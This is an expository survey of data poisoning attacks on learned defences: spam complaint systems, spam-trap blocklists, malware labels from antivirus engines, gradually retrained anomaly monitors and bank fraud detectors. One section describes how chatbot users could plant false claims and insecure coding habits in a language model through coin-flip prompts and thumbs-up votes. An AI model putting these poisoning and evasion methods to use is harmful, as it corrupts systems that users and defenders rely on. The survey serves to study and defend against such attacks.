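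Even a small share of spam complaints can hurt a sender's delivery. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells bulk senders, those who send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts, to keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Delivery suffers above 0.1% and worsens as the rate rises. A sender above 0.3% also cannot get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven consecutive days.

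If a newsletter goes to 5,000 Gmail users in a day, 15 complaints produce a complaint rate of 0.3%. A cap of one complaint per account would hardly protect the sender, since the attacker would need only 15 accounts that receive the newsletter. This assumes that Google counts the forged complaints in full, but Google may well discount accounts it distrusts. Bursztein advises providers to assess whether reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence before imposing a penalty.

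Personal mail is less exposed to this attack. As Zheleva and colleagues point out, malicious users would have to report the same message or a very similar one, and they are unlikely to have it. Newsletters and mailing lists are easier targets because honest recipients already disagree about whether they are spam. A successful attack can also damage the trust system. Once the system has wrongly classified a newsletter as spam, it lowers the trust scores of readers who correctly report that it isn't.

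### Spam traps that catch innocent servers

Blocklists can label a sender as abusive without any user reports. A blocklist is a published list of mail servers or domains that its operator considers sources of spam, and many receiving servers check one before accepting a message. Operators rely heavily on spam traps, which include email addresses that they set up and never disclose. No legitimate sender should know such an address, so operators treat mail sent to it as strong evidence of spamming.

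*HADES Attack* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) showed that this reasoning can fail. An outsider may be able to find a spam trap and make an innocent server send mail to it. The operator then records a real message from a real server but draws the wrong conclusion about the server's owner. This evidence involves no human judgement, unlike a user's vote.

Li and colleagues tested the weakness with their own mail servers and got them onto the lists of 14 of the 29 providers they studied. Listing took between three minutes and 24 hours, and the servers stayed listed for 7 to 30 days before automatic removal.

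The consequences could be widespread because many organisations use these lists. Li and colleagues examined 15 months of bounce messages, the notices a server returns when it rejects mail, and identified 307,244 domains that used blocklists. About 90% used Spamhaus, one of the 14 affected providers. The users included 53 of the 100 domains that received the most mail. In a separate test of 15 popular email services, seven rejected more than 99% of messages from a server on the Spamhaus list.

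An established mail service would be harder to block than a new test server. Many services have several outgoing servers, and an attacker would need to get most of them listed to cause serious disruption. But about half of the popular domains that Li and colleagues examined had fewer than 20 outgoing servers, and up to 77% of the popular servers had been on a blocklist before. The researchers did not try to block any of these services, so they showed that the risk exists but did not measure how much mail a victim would lose. Five of the 14 providers acknowledged the problem. One was willing to fix it, while others hesitated because of the cost.

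### Votes on a language model's answers

Companies that offer AI chatbots also collect feedback, often through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and some use it to train later versions. A malicious chatbot user has less control than a spammer, because the model writes the answer and the user chooses only the prompt and the vote. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether this limited control is enough to change what the model later tells other people.

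The attacker first has to get the model to produce the false claim. Hillel and colleagues did this by asking it to flip a coin and give one of two prepared answers, one ordinary and one false. In one example, the false answer was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. The attacker then upvotes the false answer and downvotes the ordinary one. The attack works best if the model gives each answer about half the time. If it never gave the false answer, there would be nothing to upvote, and if it always did, training would have little to reinforce. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the false answer in 43% of trials and the much smaller Qwen 2.5-7B in 47%.

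The researchers then trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated answers. Of these, 200 came from the simulated attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They used KTO, a training method that makes upvoted answers more likely and downvoted ones less likely. Afterwards, they asked the model about the planted claims without the coin-flip instruction.

Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about the invented animals over a true one 5% of the time. After the attack, it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added the target question to each coin-flip prompt. For false financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

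The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. In the financial news test, 100 were enough for a statistically significant effect. When the researchers mixed these with 10,000 ordinary examples, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. They attribute this to the ordinary feedback, which mostly concerns other subjects and so does little to counteract the attack. Rare words in a spam filter are similarly vulnerable because few ordinary messages contain them.

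The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 training examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model went back to its original answers about the animals and the financial news. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, because with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, 60% of the programs the model wrote failed to check the security certificate of the server they contacted. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can strengthen what a model has already learned more easily than it can replace it.

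The training method also made a large difference. The researchers repeated the test on invented animals with DPO, a common method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The model chose the false statement 11% of the time and gave it in 5% of its free answers. The paper calls these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below the 51% measured with KTO.

The researchers built the feedback records themselves and assigned the votes automatically; nobody carried out this attack on a commercial chatbot. A single user could cast 200 votes, but they would have this effect only if the provider trained on them fairly directly, accepted that many votes on one subject from one account, and kept prompts that dictate the answer. Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not test. Removing every prompt that mentions a coin would not be enough,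 because the attack worked at least as well when the researchers varied the wording, including by asking the model to pick a random bit or play a game.

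## Poisoned files and false antivirus labels in malware training sets

Malware detectors train mostly on labels from antivirus programs, so an attacker who wants a false label has to fool software instead of voting from thousands of accounts. Some attacks need no false labels, because the attacker accepts the correct label and chooses what the file contains, as in the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

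### How a file gets its label

A poisoned file usually reaches a training set through VirusTotal or a similar service, where anyone can upload files. The service stores the file and the antivirus engines' verdicts on it. People who build training sets download files from the service and label each one by how many engines flagged it. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, note that the engines often disagree about the same file. Builders therefore either trust one engine with a good reputation or take some kind of vote.

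Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that builders of training sets commonly label a file malicious if about ten or more antivirus engines flag it, and benign only if very few or none do. Several standard research datasets depend on such verdicts. EMBER, a large collection of data on Windows programs, takes its labels from VirusTotal, and BODMAS takes most of its malware family names from antivirus vendors. A mistake that many engines make about the same file can therefore affect every detector trained on these data.

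With a threshold of ten detections, getting a harmless file labeled as malware is much easier than getting malware labeled as benign. A harmless file that no engine flags needs ten false alarms to count as malware. Well-known malware that 50 engines flag has to evade at least 41 of them to fall below the threshold, and nearly all of them to count as benign.

The source of the benign examples also matters. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) explain in *Trust Under Siege* that builders often take harmless Android apps from Google Play and harmless Windows programs from a moderated software repository, and use VirusTotal mainly to find malware. Uploading disguised malware to VirusTotal would not by itself get it into these builders' benign examples.

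### Correctly labelled worms that mislead a signature generator

Researchers studied correctly labelled poison early on, in systems that generated signatures for worms, which are programs that copy themselves from one computer to another over a network. A signature here is a set of byte strings that a filter uses to recognise and block a worm. In the mid-2000s, several research groups built systems that collected samples of a new worm and derived a signature automatically.

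Roberto Perdisci and colleagues had already shown that an attacker could ruin the signatures by adding fake worm traffic to the samples. More reliable labelling prevents this. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) then showed that correct labels are not enough, because the worm's author still controls much of each sample's content. Only the part that exploits the vulnerable program has to stay the same.

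Their main target was Polygraph, a system they had designed themselves. In its simplest form, Polygraph puts every string that occurs in all the collected samples into the signature, and the filter blocks traffic that contains all of these strings. The attacker invents α useless strings and includes each of them in a given copy of the worm with probability p. By chance, some of them occur in all of the first s samples and end up in the signature. Any later copy that lacks even one of these strings gets through. The expected share of worm copies that the filter misses is

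F(s) = 1 − p^(α·p^s)

With 400 useless strings and p = 0.995, about 147 remain in the signature after 200 samples. A new copy has only a 48% chance of containing all 147, so the filter misses 52% of the attacks.

In a more aggressive version, every copy of the worm at first contains all 400 strings. Each time the defenders publish a signature, the attacker drops one string, and the signature fails until the defenders collect a sample without that string. Newsome and colleagues simulated this with a million vulnerable computers and 1,000 monitored addresses. For every sample the defenders collected, the worm infected about 0.1% of the remaining computers. If the worm only varied its code, the defenders needed five samples for a correct signature, and by then it had infected 4,990 computers. By dropping one string at a time, the attacker delayed the correct signature until the 400th sample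 and infected 330,000 computers. The simulated defenders recognised every sample correctly and distributed each new signature instantly, so real defenders would probably have done worse.

Polygraph could also score strings statistically, much as SpamBayes scores words. This version resisted both tricks. It set its blocking threshold using legitimate traffic, in which the useless strings did not occur. Newsome and colleagues defeated it by using strings from an uncommon type of legitimate request.

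Suppose ten strings always occur together in 5% of legitimate requests, and each copy of the worm includes three of the ten at random. Each string then occurs in 30% of worm copies, six times its rate in legitimate requests. The filter multiplies these ratios. A legitimate request with all ten strings scores 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, while the three borrowed strings multiply a worm's score by only 6³, or 216. The legitimate request therefore scores higher than the worm unless the worm's own strings occur in fewer than one in 280,000 legitimate requests. The defenders must either block 5% of legitimate requests or let every copy of the worm through.

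*Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes a pure availability attack, in which the attacker manipulates the signature generator into producing signatures that make the filter block traffic the protected system needs. Chung and Mok (2007) argued that an obvious remedy, testing each new signature on stored examples of normal traffic, does not work if normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they devised two attacks that the test cannot stop.

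### Backdoors planted through harmless files

An attacker can also plant a backdoor, a feature or combination of features that makes a malware detector classify malware as harmless. The attacker adds the feature to harmless programs and submits them where builders of training sets will find them. The programs enter the training set correctly labeled as benign, and the detector learns to treat the feature as a sign of a harmless file. The attacker then puts the same feature into malware so that the detector will accept it. Pseudospam does much the same to a spam filter, but uses headers instead of parts of a program.

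In 2021, Giorgio Severi and colleagues published an attack of this type that uses methods for explaining a model's decisions to find the features that influence a malware detector most. In *Being Single Has Benefits. Instance Poisoning to Deceive Malware Classifiers*, Shapira, Rosenberg and colleagues (2020) considered an earlier version very effective when the attacker can change the detector's list of features directly, but much less effective when the attacker has to produce working programs. They were comparing it with their own attack, so their judgement is not independent.

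The attack by Shapira and colleagues hides one chosen piece of malware. The researchers added inert sections to that malware and to harmless Windows programs, which left both working as before. They preferred harmless programs whose features already resembled the malware's. Using the EMBER data, they repeated the attack for 100 files from each of 234 malware families, with two types of detector. The table gives the average share of the training set they had to poison.

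| Detection of the chosen malware reduced to | Detector based on decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 6.3% | 5.2% |
| 0% | 8.7% | 7.5% |

Even at the highest shares, overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, so a routine test would be unlikely to reveal the attack. An attack on a whole malware family was easier to notice. Poisoning 1% of the training set reduced the tree-based detector's accuracy on the chosen family from 95% to 47%, but also lowered its overall accuracy from 98% to 95%. A defender can look for this kind of attack by testing a few known samples from every family after each retraining. The check is much less useful if the attacker wants to protect only one file, because the detector still recognises the rest of the family.

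The attack takes many files. EMBER has 600,000 labelled training examples, so a 7.5% share is 45,000 files for one piece of malware. Shapira and colleagues estimate that complete success in practice would take a few million files. They suggest that an attacker could submit them through a large botnet, or hide the feature in a contribution to a popular open-source library. Other developers would then unknowingly build the feature into their programs.

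### Altered harmless files compared with altered malware

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a model will misjudge it. In malware detection, most studies of adversarial examples start with malicious files and make them look harmless. Kozák and Jureček (2025), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks*, also did the reverse. They adapted seven existing malware-disguising programs to make harmless files look malicious, then compared the two kinds of altered file.

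Neither altered harmless files nor altered malware was consistently better at fooling a finished detector. Across eight combinations of generator and detector, 16% to 98% of the altered harmless files fooled the detector, compared with 36% to 93% of the altered malware. The harmless files had the higher success rate in three of the eight combinations.

For the poisoning test, Kozák and Jureček put the altered files into training sets under their true labels. When all the altered files came from a single generator, the choice of generator made little difference. This test was not very informative, because the training sets had only 2,000 files and the unpoisoned detector caught just 62% of malware while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless files.

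A second test combined the output of all the generators in training sets of 30,000 files. At a poisoning share of 10%, the detector caught 83.9% of malware when the altered files were harmless and 86.1% when they were malicious, again at a false positive rate of 1%. At false positive rates from 1% to 5%, the harmless files reduced detection by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points more than the malicious ones. The researchers counted replacing all of one class as 100% poisoning, so their 10% appears to mean 10% of one class, or 5% of the whole training set.

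A likely explanation is that the altered harmless files resemble malware, so training on them as benign makes the detector more tolerant of real malware. The difference is small, and the researchers trained only one type of detector on the poisoned data. Many of the files also came from generators aimed at a different type. Even so, a defender who checks only the files labeled malicious could miss the more harmful poison among those labeled benign.

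### Making antivirus engines flag harmless apps

False labels give an attacker much more influence over what a detector learns. Many antivirus engines still rely heavily on signatures of known malware, so they may flag a whole program because of one small piece, even if that piece never runs. Lan and colleagues' AndroVenom method uses this to turn harmless Android apps into false examples of malware.

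The attacker adds a tiny file that many antivirus engines already recognise as malicious. The file goes into a part of the app that common trained detectors ignore, and it does nothing when the app runs. The detector therefore calculates the same features as before, but the app's label changes from benign to malicious. The attacker can also choose which malware family the engines assign the app to.

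Lan and colleagues uploaded 160 of these apps to VirusTotal, where an average of 13 of 62 engines flagged each one, more than the usual threshold of about ten. As a control, they submitted 20,284 apps repackaged without the extra file, and no engine flagged any of them. VirusTotal deleted the 160 apps at the researchers' request. To avoid contaminating other people's data, they simulated the rest of the attack by changing labels in their own training set of about 33,000 apps.

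They tested three ways of describing an app. Drebin lists features such as permissions and network addresses, MaMaDroid summarises the order in which the app calls system functions, and MalScan analyses which functions call which others. The table shows how much malware the detectors caught at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

| Features and type of detector | No poison | 1% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
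|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear model | 60.1% | 56.9% | 39.7% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 85.2% | 83.9% | 76.8% |
| Drebin, neural network | 54.9% | 43.3% | 6.2% |
| MaMaDroid, decision trees | 60.0% | 56.4% | 50.1% |
| MalScan, decision trees | 67.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Lan and colleagues summarise the damage as a 15% loss of detection at a 1% poisoning share when the detector may raise very few false alarms. In their detailed results, detection at that share fell by 1 to 12 percentage points in the large test and by 5 to 20 points in a small one with 800 training apps. The 15% is close to the average relative decline in the small test. The neural network's 12-point drop is uncertain because its results differed greatly between random splits of the data, even without poison. If the operator accepted a false positive rate of 1%, the same poison reduced detection by at most two points in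 the large test and by 3 to 9 points in the small one. The 10% column is an extreme case because a fifth of the harmless apps then have a false label.

A targeted attack needs far fewer files. The attacker submits slightly different copies of one harmless app, each with the extra file that makes antivirus engines flag it. The detector then learns that apps with these features are malicious and blocks the original too. Lan and colleagues simulated this attack on TikTok with as few as five copies, about 0.015% of the training set. At a false positive rate of 1%, four of the five detectors then flagged TikTok every time, and the fifth, a neural network, flagged it 80% of the time. Detection of real malware hardly changed.

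The result depends strongly on the detector's threshold. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires a higher score before a file is labeled malicious. At that threshold, five copies never succeeded against the linear model or the Drebin decision trees, but they succeeded 80% to 90% of the time with MaMaDroid and MalScan features. Even 1,000 copies did not make the linear model flag TikTok. The researchers tested only this one app, and they generated the copies as lists of features instead of building apps.

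They also tried a defence that removes a training example if its label disagrees with those of the most similar examples. The poisoned copies resemble one another more than they resemble other examples, so their false labels agree. With 100 copies in the training set, the attack still succeeded in at least 90% of runs at a false positive rate of 1%. At 0.1%, the defence stopped some of the attacks but also made the detector much worse. With MalScan features and no poison, it reduced detection from 67% to 19% or less.

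Detectors that examined the neglected part of the app could notice the extra file. An antivirus company could also protect well-known apps with a list of their developers' digital signatures, because the attacker cannot alter an app without invalidating its signature.

### False labels in both directions

Yang and colleagues developed Bi-Iocane, a method for Windows programs that, unlike AndroVenom, doesn't depend on a blind spot in the detector. An antivirus engine's verdict can depend on a few bytes in one place, whereas a trained detector usually uses features of the whole file, such as how often each byte value occurs or how the program's functions are connected. A very small change can therefore reverse the engine's verdict while barely changing the features the detector uses. The attacker must be able to submit files and see the verdicts, but doesn't need to know anything about the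 detector.

Bi-Iocane can make malware look benign to antivirus engines by altering the few bytes their verdicts depend on. In tests on 13 engines, it reversed an average of 91% of the verdicts while changing less than one byte in 10,000. The altered malware may no longer run, but this doesn't matter if the attacker only wants someone to train a detector on it.

In the other direction, the method inserts short fragments of malware into harmless programs. This worked on 10 of the 13 engines and reversed 86% of their verdicts. The average for all 13 is 66% if the other three are counted as 0%.

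Yang and colleagues then trained eight detectors with six types of features, using 70% of about 241,000 files for training. They chose 30 malicious and 30 harmless programs as targets and added between five and 100 falsely labelled versions of each to the training set. They counted the attack as successful if the retrained detector misjudged the unaltered original program. The labels came either from Microsoft Defender alone or from all 13 engines together.

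| Poisoned versions per target | Share per target | Share for all 60 targets | Success, Defender labels | Success, 13-engine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.004% | 0.22% | 64.6% | 56.3% |
| 10 | 0.007% | 0.40% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| 25 | 0.015% | 0.96% | 90.6% | 82.1% |
| 50 | 0.030% | 1.87% | 94.8% | 83.3% |
| 100 | 0.060% | 3.71% | 97.9% | 92.1% |

The highest success rate with the 13-engine labels was 92.08%. The detectors accepted 96.7% of the malicious targets as harmless and flagged 87.5% of the harmless ones. The poison made up 0.06% of the training set per target and 3.7% for all 60 targets. Accuracy on other files hardly changed. The detectors' average F1 score, which accounts for both missed malware and false alarms, was 97.43% without poison and at least 97.28% in every attack setting.

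The rule for combining the 13 engines' verdicts affects how hard it is to get a harmless file labelled malicious or malware labelled benign. Yang and colleagues labelled a file malicious if even one engine flagged it. Under this rule, mislabelling a harmless program takes only one false alarm, which is easier than if the threshold were ten, but malware must evade all 13 engines to be labelled benign.

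With correctly labelled files, Shapira and colleagues had to poison an average of 7.5% to 8.7% of the training set, depending on the detector, to hide one piece of malware completely. In the best case, less than 4% was enough. Bi-Iocane poisoned a share of the training set per target that was less than a hundredth of Shapira's average. This comparison is rough, because the experiments used different data and detectors and Bi-Iocane did not succeed against every target. But the gap is so large that control over the labels probably accounts for much of it.

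Yang and colleagues also tested six published defences against the strongest version of the attack. Five removed the most suspicious 5% of each class. The sixth trained separate models on different parts of the data and combined their decisions. Depending on the defence, the attack still succeeded against an average of 82% to 87% of the targets with the 13-engine labels, and 89% to 93% with the Defender labels.

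The five filters could in principle have removed all the poison, because it made up less than 4% of each class, but they evidently left much of it in place. Most such filters look for examples that are unusual for their label, and the poisoned files closely resembled ordinary programs. A filter would also have to catch nearly every poisoned version to help much. If it removed three quarters, 25 per target would remain, and the table shows that 25 were enough for a success rate of 82%.

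The researchers suggest other measures they did not test. Builders could record where each file came from and limit the number or weight of very similar files. They could also run or inspect files whose verdicts are close to the threshold or have changed suddenly. Limiting similar files should help, but the attack might still succeed about 56% of the time if a builder kept five versions of each target.

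The attack was less successful on the real VirusTotal. Yang and colleagues submitted 30 altered harmless files and 30 altered malware files, along with the originals. The average number of engines that flagged the harmless files rose from 0 to 25.9, well above the usual threshold for labeling a file malicious. For the malware, it fell from 52.4 to 29.4, so the altered files would still be labeled malicious. The researchers estimate that small changes to a file would be enough to defeat all 70 or so engines, but they did not test this.

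Both research teams put the poisoned examples into their training sets themselves. An outside attacker would need the builder of a training set to collect enough of the submitted files and keep their false labels. A builder who removes near-duplicates or accepts files only from known sources might collect few of them. Scanning the files again months later could also correct some labels, if the antivirus companies have noticed their mistakes by then.

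### Reports from outside the laboratory

There is little public evidence that anyone has used such attacks in practice. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists an incident in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual increase in reports of one ransomware family. They found that someone had submitted many samples to a popular virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples' code was 74% to 98% similar, and they all had the same compilation time. Someone had used a code-rewriting program to produce variants of a single file.

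Some of the variants did not run but were still labeled as members of the ransomware family. Detectors trained on them would have learned from harmless files. The entry classifies the incident as poisoning but doesn't report any damage to a detector or establish what the submitter wanted. The submitter might equally have been testing the rewriting program or checking which variants antivirus engines would miss.

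In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, published by Reuters in August 2015 (Menn, 2015), two former employees of Kaspersky Lab alleged that the Moscow antivirus company had secretly tricked its competitors' products into classifying harmless files as malicious, beginning more than ten years earlier. The targets supposedly included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some of the products deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. According to iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, the former employees also said that co-founder Eugene Kaspersky had ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish smaller firms that he thought were copying his software.

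Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied ever conducting such a campaign and called the accusations "meritless and simply false". When Reuters asked about emails that seemed to support the story, Kaspersky Lab replied that they might not be genuine. Eugene Kaspersky said that the company had itself been a victim of similar attacks.

The evidence that somebody was trying to cause false alarms is stronger than the evidence that Kaspersky was responsible. ITPro's *Kaspersky allegations* notes that AVG, Microsoft and others had previously noticed such a campaign but had not named a culprit. The alleged victims were antivirus products in general, and the reports do not show that anyone corrupted the training data of a learned detector.

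Open experiments had already shown how false labels could spread between companies. The head of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, told the security news site Krebs on Security (2015) that both companies had looked for ways to expose firms that accepted rivals' malware information without checking it. In one experiment, which Kaspersky publicised in 2010, as many as 14 companies flagged ten harmless files.

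Fourteen false alarms would be enough to pass a threshold of ten engines. A vote among engines protects well only if their mistakes are independent. If some engines copy verdicts from others, an attacker who fools one may gain several votes.

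## Small shifts that add up over many retraining rounds

A patient attacker can spread poisoning over many retraining rounds. The attacker starts with messages or files that the current detector only just accepts. When the defender trains on them as legitimate, the detector's threshold shifts slightly, and the next version accepts some that the previous one would have blocked. The attacker then sends those. Each version accepts the batch it receives, and a defender who compares each new version only with the last one sees just a small change.

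Gradual poisoning works best when the detector labels its own new training data. The attacker then doesn't need to cast false votes or fool antivirus engines, because anything that gets past the detector enters the training data labeled as legitimate.

### How far each attack point moves the detector

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, calculated the effect for a very simple detector that learns only what normal traffic looks like and flags everything else. The detector represents each item, such as a request to a web server, as a point in space and computes the mean of its training points, called the centroid. It flags any new point further than a fixed radius r from the centroid. It then adds accepted points to its training data, discards flagged ones and recalculates the centroid.

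The attacker wants the detector to accept a harmful item that lies outside the sphere. The best strategy is to place every attack point on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the harmful item. The detector accepts the point, the centre moves towards it, and the edge moves with the centre, so the next attack point can lie slightly further out.

Suppose the detector starts with n points and never discards any. The first attack point is at distance r from the mean of n others, so it moves the mean by r/(n + 1). The next one moves it by r/(n + 2), because the training set has grown. After i attack points, the total shift is

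r · [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≈ r · ln(1 + i/n).

Now suppose the detector always keeps exactly n points, and each new point replaces an average old one. The training set no longer grows, so every attack point moves the centre by r/n, and the total shift is

r · i/n.

The table gives the number of attack points needed when n is 1,000.

| Shift of the centre | Detector keeps all old points | New points replace average old ones |
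|---|---|---|
| 0.18r | 197 | 180 |
| r | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,389 | 2,000 |
| 3r | 19,086 | 3,000 |

If the detector keeps all its training data, each further shift of one radius multiplies the size of the training set by about 2.7, so large shifts soon become impractical. If it replaces old points with new ones, each further shift of one radius takes the same number of poisoned points.

The difference almost disappears for small shifts, and small shifts may be all an attacker needs. Somebody would notice a shift of 2r, because the new sphere would no longer overlap the original one and the detector would flag practically all the traffic it used to accept. In tests with real web traffic, Kloft and Laskov found that 20 known exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the sphere. At that distance, a detector that keeps all its data is safer mainly if it has already collected a lot. With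 100,000 points instead of 1,000, a shift of 0.18r would take about 19,700 attack points.

Discarding a random old point gives the same result on average as discarding an average one. A defender could instead discard the old point most similar to the new one, to preserve variety in the training data. In simulations of this rule, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, and in data with many dimensions it moved faster than under the simple rule. In the web traffic tests, where the detector held 250 points and discarded the one most similar to each new point, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of the 250 to get an exploit accepted.

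### Forgetting old data helps the defender and the attacker

Keeping old data also slows the detector's response to real changes in legitimate traffic. Suppose this traffic moves to a new average, still close enough for the detector to accept it. A detector that started with 1,000 points and keeps them all needs 9,000 new ones before its centre has covered 90% of the distance. One that replaces old points needs about 2,300. If the detector keeps every point, it needs almost four times as many new points to adapt, while the attacker needs about three times as many for a shift of 2r.

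A larger training set makes a detector harder to poison but slower to adapt. If the detector replaces old points, doubling the training set size n doubles both the number of attack points needed for a given shift and the number of legitimate points needed to follow a real change. Kloft and Laskov suggest a large n as a compromise, but they also argue that keeping all the data defeats the purpose of a detector meant to adapt. Developers who retrain a reward model face a similar choice about old preference data.

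Retraining less often is not an obvious solution either. Huang and colleagues point out that retraining can itself be a defence, because what an attacker has learned about the current version goes out of date. In 2011 they considered secure retraining an open problem.

### When the attacker controls only part of the traffic

The calculations so far assume that every new point comes from the attacker. Usually most of the traffic is legitimate, and it pulls the centre back. Let ν be the attacker's share of new points, and let D be the distance the centre has already moved. If new points replace average old ones, an attack point moves the centre forward by r/n, while a legitimate point moves it back by D/n on average. The expected movement per new point is therefore

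[ν · r − (1 − ν) · D] / n.

This is zero when

D = r · ν/(1 − ν).

The expected shift never exceeds this distance, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most 0.053r on average, and an attacker with half the traffic can move it by at most r. A shift of 2r would require two thirds of the traffic. The formula does not include the training set size n, so a larger n only delays the attacker, whereas reducing the attacker's share of the traffic reduces how far the centre can move.

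The limit predicted the outcome of simulated attacks well. Kloft and Laskov used the distance of each of the 20 exploits to calculate that an attacker would need between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. For the most distant exploit, with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. For the nearest, with a threshold of 5.5%, it failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. Such shares would be hard to reach on a busy website but much easier on a quiet one.

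The formula assumes that the detector keeps accepting all legitimate points. If the sphere moves far enough, some of them fall outside it and the detector discards them, so less legitimate traffic pulls the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore propose that the defender stop updating the detector when the false alarm rate gets too high. In their tests, a limit of 0.5% was high enough not to disrupt normal operation. With this limit, an attacker with 5% of the traffic could shift the centre by at most 0.058r, only slightly more than before. However, the defender has to find out which alarms are false, which takes time or labour.

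The proof also assumes that the average of legitimate traffic stays fixed, but defenders retrain because it often changes. If it moves toward the harmful item, that movement adds to the attacker's shift, and the formula does not cover this case.

### Gradual poisoning of a network monitor

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied gradual poisoning of a more complex detector, the weekly retrained network monitor mentioned earlier. It monitors all the links of a large network for unusual surges, such as those from a denial-of-service attack, which floods a target with traffic. The researchers used traffic measurements taken every five minutes on 54 links of Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main sites.

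The monitor uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the few directions in which the data vary most. The monitor treats variation along these directions as normal and flags traffic that deviates strongly from them. An attacker who plans to flood a target can first send irregular extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route. This makes the route's traffic vary more, so the method treats some of this variation as normal and the later flood stands out less.

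The attacker can do this within a single week. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues reported in an earlier abstract, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008), that the monitor missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the affected links doubled this rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Huang and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, later reported a similar increase, from 3.67% to 28% with 10% extra traffic. Their attacker could see only the traffic at the point where the chaff entered the network.

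The gradual version is called boiling frog poisoning, after the folk tale about a frog that does not notice slowly heating water. The attacker starts with a little chaff and adds slightly more each week. Much of it escapes the weekly removal of flagged traffic, so the monitor trains on it and allows more the following week. In the 2008 experiments, increasing traffic by 5% each week gave the attacker a 50% chance of evasion after three weeks, about twice the chance from adding 10% in a one-week attack.

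Huang and colleagues compared attacks that increased the amount of chaff by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% a week. At 5% and 15%, the monitor missed many more attacks within a few weeks. At the two lower rates, the same effect took many weeks, but the weekly changes were harder to notice. The experiments tested a monitor trained only on the previous week's traffic, with no older clean data to slow the shift.

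Rubinstein and colleagues also developed a more robust monitor called Antidote. Ordinary principal component analysis finds directions with high variance. Because variance depends on squared deviations, a few large spikes can change the result considerably. Antidote instead uses the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a measurement from the middle value, which a small number of spikes hardly affects. Its method of setting the alarm threshold is also less sensitive to outliers. According to Huang and colleagues, Antidote substantially reduced the influence of outliers and could reject poisoned training data. A simpler remedy, letting the original monitor use more principal components, did not help. However, an attacker who slightly alters more than half of the measurements can still move a median.

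Other continually trained detectors may be harder to steer than the network monitor. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020), in *Can't Boil This Frog*, studied poisoning of neural networks that monitor industrial control systems and continue training during operation, and found these detectors more robust.

### Bank fraud detectors that learn from missed fraud

A fraudster has a reason not to wait, because every undetected transaction brings in money. In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated attacks on six bank fraud detectors over two months. They used real transfers from an Italian bank and added mostly artificial frauds. In the simulation, the bank retrained its detector every one or two weeks and treated every unflagged transaction as legitimate.

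The simulated attacker had malware on 30 customers' computers and could see their past transfers and make new ones in their names. Before each theft, the attacker tested the planned transfer on a substitute detector, trained on other bank data, and lowered the amount until the substitute accepted it. If the real detector then accepted the transfer too, it entered the training data as legitimate, and the attacker tried larger amounts after the next retraining. If the real detector flagged the transfer, the bank protected that customer from further theft.

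The table gives the results for the attacker who raised the amounts fastest, with retraining every two weeks. Each figure is an average of three simulations.

| Detector | Stolen without inside knowledge | Victims the bank protected | Stolen with full knowledge of the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with an autoencoder | €62,549 | 84% | €279,612 |
| Random forest | €65,107 | 91% | €347,093 |
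| Logistic regression | €238,913 | 70% | €871,092 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | €264,530 | 71% | €468,046 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | 60% | €488,120 |
| Support vector machine | €349,876 | 57% | €1,029,231 |

An attacker with full knowledge could test every transfer on an exact copy of the detector, so the bank never caught one. Paladini and colleagues consider this scenario unrealistic but useful as a worst case.

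Fraudsters who moved slowly usually stole less. When the support vector machine protected the customers, fraudsters without inside knowledge stole €349,876 using the fastest strategy and €187,034 using the most cautious one. A fraudster can lose access to a victim at any time, and so has reason to steal early. An attacker who poisons a network monitor gains nothing until the final flood, and so has more reason to move slowly.

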